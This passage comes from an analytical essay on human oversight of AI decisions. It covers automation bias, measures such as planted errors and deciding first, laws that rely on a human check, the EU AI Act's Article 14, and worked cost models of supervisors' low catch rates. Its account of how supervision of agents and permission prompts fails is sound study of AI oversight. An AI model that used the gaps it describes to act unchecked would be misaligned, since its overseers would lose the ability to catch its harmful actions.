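| Measure | Accepting wrong outputs | Rejecting right ones | Time | Users' reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first, or other forcing | Fell from 64% to 48% in one experiment; later results mixed | Rose among veterinary radiologists | From none to 30 seconds per decision | More complex, less useful |
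| Explanations in general | Often no change or a rise | May fall, as people accept more of everything | Reading time | Parole chart made the tool less usable |
| Explanations that make checking cheap | Fell | May fall | May save time | May be welcome |
| Warnings | Fell, but people still did worse than without AI | May rise | Seconds | May ignore them |
| Displayed confidence | No better than an explanation alone | May rise for uncertain outputs | Seconds | Much like explanations alone |
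| Accountability for accuracy | Fell | May rise if only misses count | Longer checks | May feel pressure |
| Training with failures | More checking, uncertain effect on acceptance | May rise if training exaggerates failures | A training session | May lose trust |
| Planted errors | May fall | May rise | As long as a real case | May feel watched |

A supervisor who makes many routine decisions needs measures that take little effort each time. A 30-second wait on each of the programmer's 200 prompts would take up an hour and forty minutes a day. Deciding what the agent should do before seeing its command would be worse, because he would have to work out the command himself. He might also start answering forcing questions by reflex, as he does the prompts. Planted errors, training with failures and checks that take little effort suit him better, ideally with automatic checks that reduce the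 number of prompts.

The radiologist makes many decisions too, but she has to read each scan anyway, so recording her reading before she sees the program's suggestion adds little work. Whether recording it first improves her results depends on how her accuracy compares with the program's.

Supervisors who make only a few grave decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner or delete a company's main database, can spend an extra half hour on each, because a mistake would do much more harm than the delay. It makes sense for them to decide before seeing the AI's answer, write down their reasons and get a second opinion from someone who hasn't seen that answer, even though the evidence for forcing is mixed. Planted errors don't suit this work, because a supervisor who makes one such decision a week would need most of a year to meet 40 planted cases. A fake parole file or a false order to delete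 a database could also do harm if someone acted on it.

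## When oversight reassures more than it protects

Managers who adopt none of these measures can still tell patients, customers and regulators that a person checks the system's decisions. That assurance may be enough to get a system into use, however little the person catches. As an argument, the worry runs as follows:

1. Organisations are readier to use an AI system when a human supervises it.
2. The people who approve its use assume that the supervisor will catch most of its harmful errors.
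3. The real catch rate is often low.
4. Organisations therefore deploy some systems that they would refuse if they knew the rate.

Oversight can reassure more than it protects even when nobody is dishonest or lazy. A hospital's managers may sincerely trust a radiologist's checks, and she may work hard at them.

### Laws that rely on a human check

The best-known version of the argument concerns governments. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people can't reliably do the checking these policies call for, and that by assuming they can, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt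 faulty algorithms and harder to hold the agencies responsible.

An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having an official approve the machine's decisions without properly reviewing them. Europe's highest court has made this harder under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the court held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender's final decision rests decisively on it, even when a person could decide otherwise. But Laux and Ruschemeier add that outsiders can hardly ever prove whether a human really made a decision.

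Officials who do use their discretion can trust a system too much or too little. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges who receive risk scores for defendants have often overridden recommendations to release them. They have also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Judges who reject the advice in this way aren't showing automation bias, but their discretion doesn't protect the defendants.

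Green's main example of false security is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years. Wisconsin's Supreme Court knew of doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness but allowed judges to consider the score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and received a list of the known concerns. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

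Green finds this circular, because a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, its errors can affect sentences too. That seems a little unfair, since a court can hold that a score made no difference in one case and still expect scores to help in others. But the court relied on judges' discretion to answer doubts about the program, without evidence that judges can tell a bad score from a good one.

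### How strong is each step?

There is good evidence that individuals accept a system more readily when it includes a human role. Forecasters, for example, accepted a model once they could adjust it by two percentiles. For organisations, the evidence is mostly what officials have written. Allegheny County, in Pennsylvania, uses a program to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. In response to the worry that the program dictates decisions, the county points to the discretion of its staff. Such statements show that officials use the human role to justify a system publicly, but they might have adopted the system without one and found the justification afterwards.

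There is less evidence that the policies assume a high catch rate. Green infers this largely from what the policies leave out. They rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and none requires an agency to test how well people and the algorithm perform together before deployment. Allegheny County comes close to stating the assumption when it claims that its tool has few if any unintended harmful effects because staff use their discretion.

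But some of the documents Green read warn about over-reliance, and the EU's legislators, who addressed automation bias in the AI Act, can hardly have thought that supervisors catch every error. To test directly whether managers expect too much of oversight, researchers could ask them, before they approve a system, what share of harmful errors its supervisors will stop. The researchers could then plant errors and compare that estimate with the share the supervisors actually stop.

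The evidence that real catch rates are often low is much better, though the rates vary widely. The catch rate was 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts and 60% in the study of user-written rules. Green also cites a study in which staff overrode many of the errors made by Allegheny County's program.

A company that learns its supervisors miss most errors can change the safeguard instead of giving up the system. Google did give up on a car with a human fallback, but Anthropic kept its agent in use and replaced most permission prompts with an automated check. The argument's conclusion is easier to defend if it says that organisations deploy some systems *in a form* that they would refuse if they knew what share of errors their supervisors catch.

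### A worked example

Suppose a company is deciding whether to use the programmer's agent. The figures here are illustrative, except the 13.6%, which comes from an experiment. Each action gains the company 1 unit, reviewing an action costs 0.1, and a harmful action loses 200. One action in 100 is harmful.

Without a supervisor, the company gains 1 per action and loses 2 on average, so it ends up 1 behind. If it expects a supervisor to catch 80% of the harmful actions, the expected loss falls to 0.4. After subtracting 0.1 for review, the company expects to be 0.5 ahead, so it deploys the agent. But if she actually catches 13.6%, the average loss is about 1.73, and the company ends up an average of 0.83 behind per action.

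In general, if *g* is the gain from an action, *c* the cost of review, *e* the share of actions that are harmful, *L* the loss from a harmful action and *k* the catch rate, supervised use yields

*g* − *c* − *eL*(1 − *k*).

This is above zero when *k* is greater than 1 − (*g* − *c*)/*eL*, which is 55% in the example. The company's managers will make the same mistake if they assume any rate above 55%, not just 80%, and the real rate is below 55%.

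| Average result per action | 1% of actions harmful | 0.1% of actions harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | −1.00 | 0.80 |
| Supervisor who catches 80% | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Supervisor who catches 13.6% | −0.83 | 0.73 |

If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, the agent is worth using without a supervisor. Review is then worthwhile only if it catches at least half of the harmful actions, so using a supervisor who catches 13.6% is a net loss.

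False reassurance therefore changes the decision only for middling agents. With no supervisor, the company should accept an agent if fewer than 0.50% of its actions are harmful. A supervisor who catches 80% of harmful actions would raise that limit to 2.25%, but one who catches 13.6% would raise it only to 0.52%. If the company assumes 80% when the real figure is 13.6%, it wrongly accepts agents whose rate of harmful actions is between 0.52% and 2.25%. Agents below that range are worth using anyway, and the company would reject those above it even if it assumed an 80% catch rate.

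Managers can also mistake a low catch rate for a low error rate. If they expect ten harmful actions in 1,000 and a catch rate of 80%, they expect the supervisor to stop eight. When she stops only one or two, they could conclude that she is missing most of them. But if they trust the 80% figure, they will instead conclude that the agent makes about two harmful errors in 1,000, and they may give it more work. They will believe this until someone discovers the harm she missed.

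The example simplifies several things. It ignores the harmless actions that a supervisor rejects by mistake. If she rejects 2% of all harmless actions and the company loses the gain from each, both supervised results fall by about 0.02. The example also assumes that when she stops a harmful action, the agent finds a safe way to do the same job. It gives every harmful action the same cost, but one deleted database could outweigh years of small losses. It uses the same catch rates in both columns, although people tend to miss more errors as errors become rarer. Finally, it assumes the company pays for all the harm its agent does.

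### Why a better AI can get less effort from people

Economists have a different explanation for poor supervision, in which inattention is a deliberate choice rather than a result of bias or error. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm with one employee and one AI, both looking for the best of several projects. The AI has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, at no cost. The employee's chance of learning this depends on how hard she works, and she dislikes effort. If neither learns anything, the firm chooses no project, because choosing blindly would be worse.

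Suppose the AI has the final say, and the employee gains *b* if the firm carries out the project she prefers. Her effort matters only when the AI fails to find an answer, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. The benefit to her of a slightly higher chance of finding the answer is therefore proportional to (1 − *E*)*b*, and she stops when the burden of more effort would outweigh that benefit. As the AI improves, 1 − *E* shrinks and she works less.

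The result is much the same if she has the final say, except that she also avoids having the AI's choice imposed on her. If the AI's preferred project would give her only a fraction β of *b*, the value of her effort is proportional to (1 − *E*β)*b*, which is larger than when the AI has the final say. A firm may therefore give a person the final say partly to keep her working. If she likes the AI's choice as much as her own (β = 1), having the final say makes no difference to her effort.

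The loss of effort can outweigh the AI's contribution. Suppose the employee and the firm want the same thing, and that she would find the best project 80% of the time without an AI, a chance that falls in proportion to 1 − *E* when she has one. An AI that succeeds half the time then cuts her own chance to 40%. Together they succeed 70% of the time (the AI's 50%, plus 40% of the other half), less than the 80% she would manage alone. The AI would have to succeed 75% of the time just to match that 80%.

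Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may do better with an "unreliable" AI, meaning one that is less reliable than the technology allows. It might even prefer an "antagonistic" AI, which is biased towards choices the employee dislikes so that she works harder to avoid them. Neither is attractive where an error could injure someone. In the model, a better AI always helps the firm if the employee's effort doesn't respond much to the AI's quality, or if her interests are far enough from the firm's. If the AI is close to perfect, the firm should replace her with it.

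The paper contains no data, so it shows only that effort could fall this far. The employee's job also differs from a supervisor's. In the basic model, the AI either finds the right answer or finds nothing, so she fills gaps and never has to catch a wrong answer. But a supervisor has the same incentive to make less effort as the AI improves, because her check is useful only if the system has made an error, and a better system makes fewer errors.

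Warnings and training can correct false beliefs about a system, but the employee in the model already knows exactly how good the AI is and still makes less effort. The firm therefore has to change her incentives. Athey similarly says in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people whose jobs AI partly does.

### What an effective supervisor needs

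A company that can't assume its supervisors are effective needs a way to tell whether they are. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and proposes four conditions a person must meet to do that.

| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what the system does or what follows from it | The stop button is broken, or nobody acts on her objections |
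| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise the risk and what would avert it | A prompt doesn't show which folder a command will empty |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out, which includes keeping her attention on the job | The work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due | A recruiter has to prevent unfairness and also hire only the strongest candidates |

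A supervisor needs all four. The captain of the Vincennes had the power to hold fire but lacked epistemic access. A bored tester may have the power to refuse a command and its full text in front of him, but not read it.

Requiring people to justify their decisions can help or hinder oversight. It may make them pay more attention. But if a hospital requires a written report only when the radiologist overrules the program, she may accept a finding she doubts because she couldn't defend her hunch on paper. Green lists written justification for overrides among the measures that deserve testing, and this risk is one reason to test it before relying on it.

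Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw a similar list from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that used AI agents. A supervisor needs to know the system's capabilities and limits, see what it is doing, control its behaviour and intervene in time. Timing matters more with agents, because a small mistake can spread through several connected systems before anyone reacts. They conclude that the people who build agents and the organisations that deploy them should share the work of oversight instead of leaving it to each user.

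Conditions like these help explain why supervision failed, but they can't show in advance that it will work. Sterz and colleagues say effectiveness comes in degrees and don't specify how much is enough. A company could confirm that its programmers have a refuse button, a readable prompt, regular breaks and good intentions, and still have a catch rate below the 55% it needs. Completing such a checklist might even add to the false reassurance.

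### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (*Article 14*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). High-risk systems include many used in education, credit scoring and criminal proceedings, and AI used as a safety component of certain products.

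The developers, whom the Act calls providers, must enable the supervisor to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also enable her "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires the organisations using a system, the deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

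None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish the technical standards that will set out how providers can comply.

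Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the Act requires awareness of automation bias, when what matters is how often it happens. The experiments on warnings give reason to doubt that a paragraph in the user manual would be enough, though a provider might think it is. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the duty more strictly, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a notice that changes nobody's behaviour doesn't make oversight effective.

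Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the AI Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but the deployer controls the supervisor's workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how much she over-relies on the system. They would read the deployer's duties under Article 26 as covering automation bias too.

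Proving a breach would be difficult. One wrong decision rarely establishes automation bias, and re-running a supervisor's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to compare the supervisor's decision with. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job, and an AI selects four men and three women for interview. The provider counts a result as unfair if the women's selection rate is below 80% of the men's, and here it is 75%. A supervisor who approves the list may have deferred to the AI, or she may have reasonably judged that a difference of one person does not prove unfairness.

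The Act's coverage also has a gap. Some systems in sensitive fields escape the high-risk rules if the provider decides that they pose no significant risk, for example because they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias could make a system influential even when it is only supposed to support a decision. Article 14 wouldn't apply to such a system, because the provider would already have classed it as posing no significant risk.

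Stricter rules could backfire if they punish only over-reliance, because providers would then have a reason to make supervisors doubt every recommendation. Supervisors would reject good recommendations, which would harm the deployer and the people the decisions concern.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the coming standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases such as algorithm aversion. This would keep the rules up to date, but companies can't yet learn from research which measures will work in their own case. For example, the results on forcing people to decide first are mixed. Laux and Ruschemeier also mention testing each oversight arrangement directly, which they think legislators will find too expensive to require everywhere. Testing needn't be very expensive for frequent, routine decisions. If supervisors stopped 30 of 40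 planted errors, their catch rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between about 60% and 86%, which would be enough for the company in the worked example.

Such a test would also need a pass mark. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that it is still hard to define when oversight counts as effective under the Act, or when a supervisor understands a system's limits well enough. The example suggests that no single pass mark would suit every system, because the share of errors a supervisor needs to catch depends on how often the system errs and how much harm each error does.

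### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what it did. The term alludes to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the operator's expense.

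Green, who cites Elish's work, describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers who used it, and so did the police chief, who said the investigation had failed, not the software. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had put the system's error rate at 96%, and he and his colleagues had chosen to use it.

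Better checking would not easily have fixed such a system. Out of 100 matches, 96 would be wrong and 4 right. If officers kept all the right matches and rejected 90% of the wrong ones, they would still act on about ten wrong matches, so about seven in ten of the people they pursued would be the wrong person. Green concludes that the leaders who decided to use the system bear more responsibility than the officers closest to the arrest.

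Operators are sometimes to blame, and the conditions for effective oversight help to show when. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A Patriot crew member with seconds to judge a target lacks the knowledge he would need. The Uber operator in Tempe could have watched the road, but investigators blamed Uber as well as her.

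The moral crumple zone changes the argument at the start of this section, because it gives an organisation a reason to want a supervisor even if its managers know that she catches very little. Suppose that in the worked example, blaming her lets the company escape nine-tenths of each loss, so that a harmful action costs it 20 instead of 200. With 1% of actions harmful and a catch rate of 13.6%, the company gains 0.73 per action, while everyone else loses about 1.56. Publishing the true catch rate would not change the company's decision, which would change only if it had to bear more of the harm itself.

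Organisations can also change how they describe a system to suit their needs. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers receive. According to Green, the service praises the algorithm as objective and precise, but answers critics by calling it a second opinion that staff must review. This lets the service credit the algorithm for good results and blame staff for not catching bad ones.

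### What can be said for weak supervision

Supervisors do more than catch errors. A person refused a loan or a benefit may want to question someone who can give reasons and change the decision. A supervisor who catches few errors can still fill that role, provided that their reasons are on record. Lumbroso discusses a study of Virginia's courts, where judges used their discretion around the same risk score in racially patterned ways. The judges didn't have to record their reasons in a form others could assess, so the pattern became visible only when researchers analysed the sentences in bulk. He proposes that every important decision carry a note of what would have changed it, which another person could then test.

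A right of appeal may also catch errors that routine supervision misses. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong, and that 30% of the people who receive a wrong decision appeal, compared with 2% of everyone else. Reviewers will receive 256 appeals, and 60 of them, nearly one in four, will concern real errors. Only one in 50 of the decisions read by a supervisor who checks them all will be wrong, so reviewers of appeals are looking for something much less rare. The person appealing can also supply facts that the system never had.

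Green is sceptical of such rights. People can use them only if they know about them and have the means, and the harm has often happened by the time anyone acts. He also doubts that reviewers judge algorithms well. In the example, even perfect reviewers would correct only 60 of the 200 errors. Appeals are therefore a useful addition where a decision can be reversed, such as the refusal of a benefit, but they do not protect against a deleted database or a wrongful shooting.

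Defenders of weak checks can also point out that stopping some harm is better than stopping none. That is a good reason to keep a supervisor, but not a good reason to deploy the system. In the worked example with 1% of actions harmful, a supervisor who catches 13.6% of them prevents a loss of 0.27 per action and costs 0.1. A company that has already decided to use the agent should keep her, because she reduces its loss from 1.00 to 0.83 per action. But the company would still do better not to use the agent.

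Refusing a system can also lose value. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the company in the example gives up 0.80 per action by refusing the agent. A rule that required proof of effective human oversight before any deployment would block this agent, even though it needs no supervisor. Green would instead have agencies explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and produce evidence for any human oversight they rely on, before the public or an elected body approves the algorithm. He accepts that a trustworthy algorithm could decide mostly or entirely by itself when the decision calls for little human judgement. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, because he thinks they would be unjust even with perfect accuracy and supervision.

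Whether an agency should refuse a system also depends on what happens instead. The worked example gives refusal a value of zero, which is right if the work doesn't get done. But someone has to assess benefit claims and read mammograms. Suppose that staff who do the work by hand cost 0.5 per case and make harmful errors in 0.8% of cases. Each case then yields 1 − 0.5 − 1.6, or −1.1, which is worse than the −0.83 from the badly supervised system. An agency that refused the system because its supervisors miss most errors would leave people worse off. If the staff made harmful errors in only 0.5% of cases, the result by hand would be −0.5, and refusal would be right. To decide, an agency needs to know how often its own staff make harmful errors, as well as the supervisors' catch rate.
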